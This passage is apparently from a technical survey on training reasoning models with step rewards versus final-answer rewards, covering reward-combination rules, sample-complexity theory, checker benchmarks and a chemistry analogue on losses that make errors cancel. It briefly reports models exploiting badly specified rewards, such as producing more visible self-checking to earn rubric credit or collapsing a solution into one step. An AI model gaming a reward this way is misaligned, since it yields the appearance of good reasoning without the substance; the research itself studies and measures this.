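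| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps that match the reference | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |

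Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces. GPT-4o often found contradictions in those traces, which were much longer than the reference solutions. The reward checked each calculation against the reference, but not whether the model's steps agreed with each other. Adding a small weight on the final answer shortened the traces and raised the share of valid ones to 60 percent, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

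This is suggestive evidence that rewarding steps separately can make them less consistent. However, Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the difference in validity between step-only and answer-only training is about 8 of 45 questions. The paper's abstract also reports that step-only training produced more valid steps and closer lengths, but the results show the opposite.

The best weight for step rewards varies across experiments. In the table above, a weight of 10 percent did worse than none. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training on only the answers to logic problems made models worse at abductive reasoning, which works back from observations to an explanation. A weight of 20 percent on matching a reference trace was enough to reverse the decline.

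Xie, Zhao and colleagues tested a more elaborate step reward on larger models. For each of 16,000 problems, GPT-5 compared right and wrong attempts and wrote a rubric of good moves and likely mistakes. During training, a judging model decided which rubric items an attempt satisfied and at which step. The method compared each step's rubric score with scores for the same step number in other attempts at the problem, then added the result to the usual reward for a right answer, which applied to the whole attempt.

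The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. DAPO, the answer-only method, used the same training settings. Rubrics as Rewards gives one rubric score to the whole attempt.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answer only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole attempt | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

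Most of the improvement over answer-only training came with the step-by-step scores. Some of the rest may come from knowledge that GPT-5 put into the rubrics, which answer-only training lacks.

Step-by-step scores also improved the reasoning. With them, the smaller model correctly answered 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics contest, and the judge found no wrong steps in those solutions. With whole-attempt rubric scores, it answered 12 correctly, two of them with a wrong step. Step-by-step scores also reduced the share of attempts that got stuck in repeated self-correction from 48 to 27 percent. The whole-attempt score had rewarded visible checking, so the model learned to produce more of it.

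The step reward also failed when Xie, Zhao and colleagues removed the comparison between attempts. Average accuracy fell to 56.8 percent, and the model began to write its whole solution as a single step.

### How developers train reasoning models now

Despite these gains, most published methods for training reasoning models still reward only the final answer, sometimes with a small reward for format, as DeepSeek-AI did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes answer rewards as common in mathematics, coding and games because they are easy to obtain wherever a program can check the result. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) treats process supervision as useful and examines how to add it without losing the reliability of an answer check.

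Step rewards are therefore mainly a research topic and an optional addition to answer rewards. Companies may use them in commercial models without publishing the details.

### Whether final answers carry enough information

Under outcome supervision, the learner has to work out which steps deserve credit. Theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much extra data this requires.

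Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not require much more. They start from a fixed collection of traces made by an old model. Each trace comes with a total reward, which is the sum of step rewards that the learner cannot see. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals, and then uses them to train a new model. Up to a constant factor, the error in the total reward that the learner predicts for the new model is at most

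H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of traces, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new model is more likely than the old one to reach a given state and take a given step there. The number of traces required grows in proportion to C and to the cube of H. Methods given the reward for every step also need data in proportion to C, so using only total rewards multiplies the data required by at most a polynomial factor in H.

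The proof has to deal with canceling errors, because the fitted step rewards could be badly wrong and still give the right totals, just as two wrong estimates give the right profit in trace B. Suppose the rewards add up to 5 too much before a certain state and 5 too little after it. If many traces pass through that state by different routes, and what follows doesn't depend on the route taken, then the totals can match only if nearly every route in is 5 too high and nearly every route out is 5 too low. So a new model that combines those routes differently will still get nearly the right total.

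This argument requires traces to share states. For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, so once two traces differ by a word, they share no later states. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole traces, which can be enormous. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 good steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million.

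Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final verdicts it takes to tell whether an early step was good or bad. This analysis treats texts with the same meaning as one state. It assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between the two cases, where η is less than 1. If the difference is Δ² immediately after step t, at most η^(H−t)Δ² remains in the final verdict. When that quantity is at most 1, a test whose two error rates add up to no more than ε needs at least

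n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

traces. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps between the step in question and the answer. With a million traces, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, final verdicts can reveal the quality of steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. Doubling the number of traces adds only 6.6 steps in the first case and about 2 in the second.

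Even in a short trace, the final answer can be weak evidence about an early estimate. Suppose the model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of about 2 percent. The profit then falls within 2 of the true value 8.1 percent of the time if the revenue estimate is exactly right, and 4.8 percent of the time if it is 20 too high. Reliably telling these cases apart from verdicts on the final profit alone would take hundreds of attempts, whereas one accurate label on the revenue estimate would be enough.

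The two results differ in their assumptions about coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's guarantee is useful only if C stays moderate as traces get longer. Emadi argues that C grows exponentially when every step can fail, even if texts with the same meaning count as one state. For example, if the old model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and the new one 99 percent, the new model is about 14,000 times as likely to complete 100 steps without an error. The old model's traces would contain almost no examples of the error-free traces the new model produces.

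Emadi's result holds only if η is less than 1. If different states always lead to different later states, the signal does not decay. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in artificial chains with known values of η, but the experiments with language models tested other parts of the theory. It is therefore uncertain how quickly the signal decays in real traces.

The papers also address different problems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie want a model that earns a high total reward, so a false step does no harm if it doesn't change the total. Emadi wants to identify the bad step. When later steps keep an early error from showing in the final verdict, that error also has little effect on the chance of a right answer. Outcome supervision could then produce good answers while leaving many early errors in place, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues observed on GSM8K.

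Learning from final rewards can be hard even when traces are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study models that collect new traces as they learn, and show that final rewards are enough under a related coverage condition. They also construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of traces needed to learn it grows exponentially with d when only final rewards are given, but roughly with the square of d when step rewards are given.

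Learning can be much easier with feedback on parts of a trace than with a single verdict on the whole. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyzes yes-or-no feedback on m equal segments of a trace. Its bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor exp(R/2m), where R is the largest total reward a trace can earn. If R is 20, that factor is about 22,000 for one verdict on the whole trace and about 12 for verdicts on four segments. The paper proves that an exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable.

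Emadi likewise finds that evenly spaced checks work best when every step blurs the signal equally. A trace of 100 steps with a limit of 32 would need at least three checks before the final answer. Emadi's model allows a check to be any measurement of the state the trace has reached, so a check could test whether several estimates fit together rather than grade individual steps.

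## When every step passes and the answer is wrong

A process reward model scores each step separately, but comparing or rewarding whole attempts requires a single score for each attempt. The rule for combining the step scores determines how much one bad step matters. It also relies on an assumption about how errors are distributed across the steps, which can be badly wrong.

### Turning step scores into one score

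Three rules for combining step scores into a score for the whole trace are common. Palandye and colleagues used an average, rewarding the share of steps that matched a reference. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. A third rule takes the lowest score, on the principle that a trace is only as good as its worst step. These rules can rank the same traces differently.

| Trace | Step scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
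|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Q | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| R | Forty steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Trace R comes first by the average and the minimum but last by the product, because the product falls with every step that scores below 1. Trace Q has one step that is as likely wrong as right, yet its average is still 0.94. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 1 would raise that average to 0.97 and leave Q's product and minimum unchanged. Training on the average can therefore reward a model for padding its traces, while training on the product favors short traces even when a problem needs more steps.

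The minimum step score is difficult to use when only final answers are labeled. Jia and colleagues trained a scorer that estimates, at each point in a trace, the probability pₜ that something has already gone wrong. The highest pₜ plays the same role as the lowest step score. When they trained the scorer by matching that highest value to the verdict on the answer, it soon produced meaningful estimates only at the last step. The complete trace is enough to predict the verdict, so training did not force the earlier estimates to be informative.

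Their solution is a weighted average in which each pₜ has a weight proportional to e^(pₜ/α). A very small α gives the maximum, and a very large one gives the plain average. If pₜ is 0.01 at the first five steps and 0.5 at the last five, the plain average is 0.255, while the weighted average with α = 0.1 is 0.496. Suspicious steps have the most influence on the result, but every step keeps some weight, so training also adjusts the early estimates.

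Using the minimum or the product assumes that a trace is right if and only if all its steps are right. Traces A and B in the profit example are both counterexamples.

### The chance that every step is right

Suppose a model solves problems in ten steps and gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Over 100 problems, the model makes ten errors at each step, or 100 in all. It gets every step right on 90 problems if the errors all fall on the other ten, and on none if each problem has exactly one error.

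In general, if step i is right with probability pᵢ, the chance P that all n steps are right satisfies

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because a trace cannot be fully right more often than its least reliable step. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the steps' separate error chances. Estimating P with the minimum therefore assumes the most favorable case, in which errors occur on the same problems, while estimating it with the product assumes that errors are independent.

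P, the probability that every step is right, equals the product of each step's probability of being right given that all earlier steps are right. A scorer that accurately estimated these conditional probabilities could multiply them without assuming that the steps are independent. Accuracies measured separately for each step aren't conditional on the earlier steps being right, so their product can be far from P.

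If a step passes just by being close to the true value, every step can pass and the final answer can still be wrong. Suppose the errors in revenue and costs are independent and spread evenly over the range that the 1 percent tolerance allows. Both estimates then always pass, but the profit calculated from them is within 2 of the true value only 19 percent of the time.

Longer traces have a wider gap between the average step accuracy and the product of the step accuracies. Emadi considers 100 independent steps that are each right 99 percent of the time. The expected number of right steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.37. (Without independence, that chance could be anything from 0 to 0.99.) Emadi concludes that rewarding the sum of step scores favors traces that are mostly correct but still invalid.

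Rewarding the product directly gives the model little signal while its steps are unreliable, because improving one step raises the chance of a fully correct trace only when all the other steps are correct. In a trace of 100 independent steps that are each correct 95 percent of the time, the other 99 are all correct only 0.6 percent of the time for any given step. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the steps become more reliable.

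In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure both quantities directly on geometry problems. They built a benchmark called GeoGoal from program-verified proofs by turning each statement in a proof into a number that a model must find. For example, a statement that two segments are equally long becomes a question about the ratio of their lengths, with the answer 1. The last of these sub-goals is the answer to the original problem. For each model, they report the share of sub-goals it got right, the share of problems on which it got all of them right, and the second figure divided by the first, which they call the consistency ratio. The test has 256 problems and deliberately favors long proofs.

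| Model | Sub-goals right | All sub-goals right | Consistency ratio | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 82.8% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 37.1% | 42.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.4% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct | 63.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.8% | 31.6% | 70.5% | 42.6% |

The last two rows show that the average can be a poor guide to how many chains a model completes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got many more sub-goals right than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but completed only about an eighth as many problems. On the problems it failed to complete, it still got 62 percent of the sub-goals right on average, compared with 19 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Its errors were spread across many problems, while those of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were concentrated on problems where it got few sub-goals right. Qwen2.5-VL-32B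 would therefore score higher under a reward equal to the average but much lower under a reward for complete chains.

The final column shows that, on this test, a wrong sub-goal is weak evidence of a wrong final answer. Since the final answer is itself a sub-goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have answered correctly with at least one other sub-goal wrong on 38.3 percent of the problems, nearly half of those it got right. One likely reason is that the sub-goals come from one particular proof, and a model can reach the answer without using all of them.

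Chen, Fu and colleagues used the average as a reward because it gives partial credit to a model that cannot yet complete a chain. They trained two small models on 256 problems and report average gains over the untrained models of 9.7 percent on geometry tests and 8.0 percent on general mathematics. So the average can be useful for training a weak model, even though it is a poor measure of whether a trace is coherent.

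### Sound steps that do not establish the answer

The clearest evidence that sound steps can lead to a wrong answer comes from questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) call a trace locally sound if the passages and earlier steps support every substantive step. They call a response globally sufficient if it meets two further conditions. The trace must pursue what the question asked (alignment), and its claims, if true, must establish the submitted answer (closure). A response that is locally sound but globally insufficient falls into what they call the local-global gap.

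One question asks which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. In its trace, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was born first. It then answered *Please Give*. More evidence or reasoning could not have helped, because the trace had already established the right answer. This failure is called answer decoupling.

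The same question can illustrate the other two types of failure. In path deviation, the model might work out which film came out first. Each step could be true, but the trace would answer a different question. In incomplete reasoning, the model might find Jewison's year of birth and stop before finding Holofcener's. The trace would address the right question but could not support either answer.

To find out how common these failures are, Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from three tests and kept the 866 for which the supplied passages determined the answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered all of them, giving 2,598 responses. Two people judged each response, and a third settled disagreements. The judges assessed the steps and the alignment before they saw the submitted answer, and closure before they saw the correct one, so that a wrong answer could not influence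 their view of the steps.

In 313 responses, the trace failed to address the question or to establish the submitted answer. In 145 of these (46.3 percent), every step was sound. Answer decoupling accounted for 69 of the 145, path deviation for 51 and incomplete reasoning for 25.

Only about 7 percent of traces with all sound steps ended in a wrong answer, but these traces account for 132 of the 484 wrong answers, or 27 percent. A perfect check of every step would have accepted all 132. Conversely, 371 responses contained an unsound step but still addressed the question and supported the answer they gave, as trace D does.

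Chu and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers could detect the failures. They used three established checkers that compare claims with the evidence (RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore) and added two judges that are not given the evidence. One judge compares the question with the trace to assess alignment, and the other compares the trace with the submitted answer to assess closure. All five had to accept at least 95 percent of the 1,914 responses that were both sound and sufficient. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that they caught under that requirement.

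| Kind of response | Number | Best evidence checker | Alignment judge | Closure judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation, all steps sound | 51 | 11.8% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning, all steps sound | 25 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Answer decoupling, all steps sound | 69 | 10.1% | 17.4% | 56.5% |
| All three types together | 145 | 11.0% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| At least one unsound step | 539 | 40.8% | 51.8% | 13.7% |

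The evidence checkers caught at most 11.0 percent of the responses in the gap, compared with up to 40.8 percent of traces with unsound steps. This is to be expected, since the checkers look for unsupported claims and the responses in the gap contain none. AlignScore, one of the three checkers, ranked the 145 responses slightly worse than chance. The two new judges did much better, each mainly on its own type of failure. Chu and colleagues also propose E-Closure, a method for training a model to maintain these links while it writes.

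The study's setup limits how far its percentages apply. The models are small by current standards and answered without an extended reasoning mode. The passages always contained the answer, and the screening removed a third of the questions. The labels are also uncertain. Before the final decisions, when one person's judgments put a response in the gap, the other person's did too 77 percent of the time.

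Larger models probably make fewer such errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same responses, it found fewer from Qwen3-32B than from Qwen3-8B in which every step passed but the answer was wrong. This held on all three tests. The share fell from 5.0 percent for the 8B model to 0.4 percent for the 32B model on the easiest test, and from 11.0 to 5.9 percent on the hardest.

### Wrong answers with correct steps in mathematics

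Studies of mathematics problems report the same pattern, but on weaker evidence. Emadi examined 50 traces on grade-school problems from GSM8K, using a program to check whether the numbers in each step's calculation were consistent. In eight traces (16 percent), the answer was wrong even though at least four-fifths of the steps passed, and in six of those, every step passed.

The program could not detect when a model had set up a problem wrongly or copied the wrong number at the end. It would give full marks to someone who multiplied correctly when the problem called for addition. Emadi therefore presents the test as an illustration and makes no claim about how often this happens.

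Xie, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge the steps, which can in principle detect a bad setup. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with one attempt at each, the judge accepted every step in 4 of the 26 wrong answers from the untrained Qwen3-8B, 4 of 17 after training with a rubric score for the whole attempt, and 3 of 16 after training with a rubric score for each step. A single case changes these shares by 4 to 6 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show whether step rewards make such cases more or less common. In a larger sample from the untrained model, on the training problems, the judge accepted every step in 18 of 609 wrong answers, or 3 percent.

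In many of these cases, the judge may have missed an error. It was told to assume that earlier steps were correct when it assessed each new one. In exact mathematics, if the first step is right and each later step follows from the ones before it, the last step must be right too. So the judge must have missed an error unless the wrong answer came from outside the steps, as when a model misreads the question, runs out of space before finishing or writes down a different answer from the one it derived.

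If each of the 609 wrong traces contained a single wrong step, a judge that missed only 3 percent of wrong steps would produce about 18 wrong traces in which every step appeared to pass. The judge would have to miss a larger share to account for the AIME figures, but competition problems are harder to judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues found that human judges and the model that scored rubric items agreed on 89 percent of items. That comparison did not cover the judge that decided whether steps were correct.

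The argument from exact mathematics doesn't apply to the profit example or the film question, where even a perfect judge of individual steps would accept some traces that end in a wrong answer.

### How well step scorers detect contradictions

A scorer that compared each step with the others could catch some of these failures. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers do this. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error, such as a step that contradicts another step, a false statement or a missing condition. The resulting set has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. Volunteers checked a sample and found more than 92 percent of the changes correct and reasonable.

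The score combines how well a model recognizes wrong steps with how well it recognizes right ones, and random guessing gets 50. The table gives the average for each group of scorers.

| Scorer | Contradictory step | False statement | Missing condition | Redundant step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 open process reward models | 58.1 | 61.5 | 54.4 | 50.5 |
| 7 open language models as judges | 61.2 | 56.4 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
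| 4 proprietary language models as judges | 68.6 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| People | 85.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

Contradictions were not unusually hard to recognize. For the process reward models, they were slightly harder than false statements and easier than missing conditions, and for the open language models they were the easiest of the four. Every group scored far below humans on all four. Scores also varied widely within groups. Among the process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 71.1 on contradictions, while Math-Shepherd, which was trained on labels from sampled continuations, scored 44.5. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher.

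Requiring every step to pass works poorly when the judge is imperfect. Many of the scorers accepted nearly every step. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95 percent of correct steps but also 87 percent of wrong ones, so it would usually miss the error in a trace with a single wrong step. GPT-4o caught 58 percent of wrong steps but also rejected 17 percent of correct ones. If those false alarms were independent, the rule would discard more than nine in ten correct traces of 13 steps, about the average length in this test.

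How well a model found bad steps also had little to do with how often it chose right answers. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose among eight attempts at each problem, ranking the attempts by the product of their step scores. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 overall on the error-detection benchmark, which is worse than guessing, but chose right answers 74.3 percent of the time on average over two mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 on the benchmark and chose right answers 73.4 percent of the time. All seven models fell between 72.7 and 75.1 percent, too close to rank them reliably.

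PRMBench also leaves out the hardest kind of inconsistency, where each estimate is acceptable alone but the two conflict, as in trace A. GPT-4o created each contradiction in the benchmark by altering a fully correct solution, so the contradictory step is normally false as well. A scorer can catch it by recognizing the false statement, without comparing steps.

The newer results from Chu and colleagues come closer to that case, because every step in the 145 responses is sound. The best evidence checker caught these responses at about a quarter of the rate at which it caught traces with an unsound step. The closure judge, which checks the link between trace and answer directly, did much better, but it still missed 30 of the 69 responses in which the trace established one answer and the model gave another.

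## Putting the error of the final difference into the training loss

When developers have the true values, they can train a model directly so that its errors cancel. They keep the loss (the penalty that training reduces) on each estimate and add a loss on the combination of estimates. The evidence for this method comes from chemistry, where researchers have used it to train networks that predict molecular energies.

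### How the added loss works

For a difference between two estimates, the loss is

L = E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] + λE[(e₁ − e₂)²]

where λ sets how much the error of the difference counts. Expanding the last square gives

L = (1 + λ)(E[e₁²] + E[e₂²]) − 2λE[e₁e₂]

The final part is the cross term, which separate scores leave out. In trace A of the profit example, the errors are 9 and −8, so the squared error of the profit is 289. If the cost error were 8 instead, the squared error of the profit would be 1, although the separate losses would still add up to 145.

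The loss can also be split into the error of the difference and the error of the sum:

L = (½ + λ)E[(e₁ − e₂)²] + ½E[(e₁ + e₂)²]

Without the added term, an error in the profit counts as much as an equal error in the total of revenue and costs. With λ = 1, it counts three times as much. A model that can't remove all its errors will therefore tend to be left with those that cancel in the profit but add up in the total.

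The added term can make one estimate less accurate. Suppose the revenue estimate is 9 too high and training can adjust only the cost estimate. The loss is then lowest when the cost estimate is too high by 9λ/(1 + λ).

| Weight λ | Error in revenue | Error in costs | Error in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

With λ = 4, both estimates are still within 1 percent of the truth, and the profit is now within 2 of the true value.

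The model can't measure its revenue error on a new problem, so it needs another way to give its cost estimate a matching error, such as using a typical profit margin. If companies of this kind usually keep 2 percent of their revenue as profit, the model can set costs at 98 percent of its own revenue estimate. A revenue estimate of 1,009 then gives costs of about 989 and a profit of about 20.

The separate losses are still necessary, because the added term would be zero even if both figures were 10,000 too high.

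For a longer combination with weights c₁, …, cₙ, the added term is λE[(c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ)²]. Expanding the square gives a cross term for every pair of estimates in the combination.

### Combining energies from several approximate methods

The energy of a molecule depends on how its atoms are arranged. The energy barrier between two arrangements largely determines how fast a reaction runs, so even a small error in the barrier can noticeably change the predicted rate. In hydrogen exchange, a hydrogen atom replaces one of the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule, and the barrier is about 9.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). In calculations by Dral and colleagues, a method that put the barrier 0.2 kcal/mol too high gave a rate about 30 percent too low at 300 kelvin for a version of this reaction with one heavier atom.

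Approximate methods differ in how fully they treat the interactions between electrons and in how many mathematical functions they use to describe the electrons. Larger sets of functions give better energies but take longer to compute. Chemists therefore often calculate with two sets and extrapolate to an infinitely large one. For the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding each other, the remaining error shrinks roughly with the cube of a number that labels the size of the set. With sets 3 and 4, this rule gives

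E∞ = (64E₄ − 27E₃) / 37 ≈ E₃ + 1.73(E₄ − E₃)

The formula magnifies any error in the change from E₃ to E₄. If a model predicts both energies 0.01 too high, the extrapolated energy is also 0.01 too high. If it predicts E₃ 0.01 too high and E₄ 0.01 too low, the extrapolated energy is 0.025 too low.

Dral and colleagues trained a network that takes the arrangement of the atoms and a label for the method, and predicts the energy that method would give. They then combined its predictions with two formulas of this kind. Direct extrapolation uses the change in energy under CCSD(T), an accurate method that requires a lot of computation. The focal-point formula uses the change under MP2, which requires less, and adds the difference between CCSD(T) and MP2 with the smaller set. Hartree–Fock, the simplest method, gives part of the energy, and both formulas treat that part separately because it approaches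 its limit faster.

For ammonia, their main network learned only the individual energies, and its errors cancelled more for CCSD(T) than for Hartree–Fock. Its errors in the two CCSD(T) energies had a correlation of 0.88. Each energy was off by 0.008 or 0.009 kcal/mol on average, but the difference between them was off by only 0.004. For Hartree–Fock, the correlation was 0.34, and the difference was off by 0.008, as much as the less accurate of the two energies.

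### Results for hydrogen exchange and ammonia

To add the combination loss, Dral and colleagues drew 16 arrangements at each training step, all with reference energies from every method in the formulas. They applied both formulas to the network's predictions and to the reference energies, then added the mean squared differences between the results to the training loss with a weight of 1. The target for each combination is calculated from energies already in the training set, so the added loss required no new data and only changes which errors training reduces most.

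For hydrogen exchange, direct extrapolation from the network's energies originally differed by 0.10 kcal/mol from the same formula applied to the reference energies. The added loss reduced the difference to 0.02 kcal/mol. The network had learned the change in the CCSD(T) energy less accurately than the change in the MP2 energy because it had fewer CCSD(T) examples and no CCSD(T) forces. With the added loss, the network's errors in the two CCSD(T) energies had a correlation of 0.98.

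The formulas for hydrogen exchange also use full configuration interaction (full CI), a method that is exact for a given set of functions but needs so much computation that only a quarter of the training arrangements had full CI energies. In one version of the training, the combined energies were accurate but the average error in the full CI energy rose to 0.04 kcal/mol. This is a mild case of trace B, with an accurate combination built from a less accurate part. The combination loss may not have been the only cause of the rise, since this version also had a loss on the curvature of the energy surface. Dral and colleagues corrected the problem by giving errors in the CCSD(T) and full CI energies three times their normal weight and errors at a fixed reference arrangement ten times their normal weight. In the final network, the full CI error was 0.013 kcal/mol on held-out data.

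Ammonia is a better test because Dral and colleagues compared networks with and without the added loss on 297 arrangements they generated after development ended. The table gives the average error in kcal/mol against their best estimate, which comes from calculations with larger sets of functions.

| Formula | Applied to reference energies | Network without the added loss | Network with the added loss |
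|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Direct extrapolation | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

With the added loss, the network's combined energies were as accurate as the formulas themselves, without extra weight on any individual energy. The remaining error came from the extrapolation, so further training on the same targets could hardly have helped. However, each result averages the predictions of five networks. Single networks varied more without the added loss, so Dral and colleagues caution that the comparison may not hold for each network.

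Dral and colleagues describe the added loss as "an option, not a requirement". Even without it, the focal-point formula's error for ammonia was a fifth of the 0.085 kcal/mol error of the best single method in the training data. Leaving it out also lets users choose a formula after training, and the choice can affect accuracy. On held-out data for hydrogen exchange, direct extrapolation had an error of 0.022 kcal/mol and the focal-point formula 0.059, while for ammonia the two errors were almost equal. For hydrogen exchange, they included both formulas in the loss so that either would remain usable.

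### Predicting the difference directly

Another approach is to train a model to predict the difference itself, so that no subtraction can magnify its errors. Chemists call this Δ-learning. The model learns the gap between the results of a method that needs little compute and one that needs much more, and users add the predicted gap to the first method's result.

*Molecular Similarity in Machine Learning of Energies in Chemical Reaction Networks* (Gugler and Reiher, 2025) compares learning total energies with learning the gap between a fast method and a slower one, CCSD(T), on 401 molecular structures from a network of related reactions. A model that learned the CCSD(T) energies directly had an average error of 0.04 hartree (about 25 kcal/mol). Learning the gap from Hartree–Fock reduced the error to 0.016 hartree (10 kcal/mol). Learning the gap from density functional theory (DFT), a fast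 method that already captures some of the interaction between electrons, gave the lowest error, 0.007 hartree (about 4 kcal/mol).

Most of this advantage came from starting with a smaller quantity. Gugler and Reiher roughly estimate that always guessing the average gap would give an error of about 0.02 hartree for Hartree–Fock and 0.01 for DFT. The trained models reduced those errors by only 20 to 30 percent. The model for total energies started from an error of about 0.07 and reduced it by more than 40 percent, but its final error was still the largest.

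The method is still used for harder problems. *XMCQDPT2-Fidelity Transfer-Learning Potentials and a Wavepacket Oscillation Model with Power-Law Decay* (2025) reports that learning the gap between two methods improved accuracy for molecules in excited states. Dral and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a series of such corrections cut the computation needed to produce reference data by 99 percent.

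Δ-learning has two main drawbacks. Users must run the faster calculation for every prediction, whereas Dral and colleagues' network predicts all the energies itself. Developers must also choose the difference before training and have results from both methods for the same arrangements. In the profit example, a model trained to predict only profit could be very accurate, but it would give no revenue or cost figures to check or use for another purpose.

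### Whether to rely on errors that cancel

Some chemists would rather remove the errors than train a model to make them cancel. An, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating error cancellation in density functional approximations via machine learning correction* that cancellation depends on which molecules are compared, so a method that relies on it may fail on new ones. They trained a correction to B3LYP, a widely used form of DFT, on the absolute energies of 18 atoms and 11 small molecules, without using any energy differences.

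On a standard set of molecules, the average error in total energy fell from 111.89 to 2.5 kcal/mol. Across 12 sets of relative energies, such as reaction barriers and the energy needed to break a bond, a weighted average error fell from 43.5 to 27.8 kcal/mol. The new correction had a lower average error than an earlier one trained partly on differences, and it was the most accurate of the three methods on 9 of the 12 sets.

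The error in total energies fell by 98 percent, and the weighted error in differences fell by 36 percent. These improvements are on different scales, but the contrast is large. Much of the original error in the totals was probably already canceling in the differences, so removing it did little to improve them.

Removing errors also made some differences less accurate. For the weak attractions between separate molecules, the weighted error rose from 2.13 to 3.03 kcal/mol. The correction uses only local information about the electrons, which does not capture these attractions well. An and colleagues suggest that such errors can become more visible once training removes others, as happened in the profit example when only the cost estimate improved.

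Their comparison does not show that training on differences is harmful, because the new correction also had far more training data (about 2.2 million points in space) and a better optimization method than the earlier one. They did not test absolute and relative losses together on the same data, which would be the closest comparison with Dral and colleagues' approach.

Ock and colleagues, by contrast, recommend strengthening error cancellation, because the networks they tested had much less of it than DFT. For DFT, the typical uncertainty was 0.38 electronvolts (eV) for a single energy but 0.25 eV for a difference between two systems that shared either a molecule or a catalyst surface. For GemNet-OC, the error rose from 0.68 eV for a single energy to between 0.86 and 0.94 eV for those differences. With the best network, the spread of errors was 71 percent smaller for very similar pairs than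 for all pairs. The paper's abstract gives the networks' best figure as 77 percent, but the detailed results attribute that figure to DFT.

Ock and colleagues also suggest that training a network to represent similar systems similarly might increase cancellation, without anyone choosing a formula in advance. GemNet-OC-Large's internal representations of similar systems were more alike than GemNet-OC's, and more of its errors canceled. However, this evidence comes from comparing two networks, and the researchers did not try such training.

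A combination loss or Δ-learning targets the right quantity when people will always use the same difference between estimates. If they may combine the estimates in many ways, more accurate individual energies are safer. Dral and colleagues' loss is a compromise because it still penalizes errors in each individual energy.

### What carries over to language models

Developers could apply the same loss to a language model if they knew beforehand how the estimates combine and had reference values for the same problem. Both conditions hold for company profits, where profit is always revenue minus costs. They often fail for open-ended questions, where the model chooses its own intermediate estimates and there may be no agreed value for any of them.

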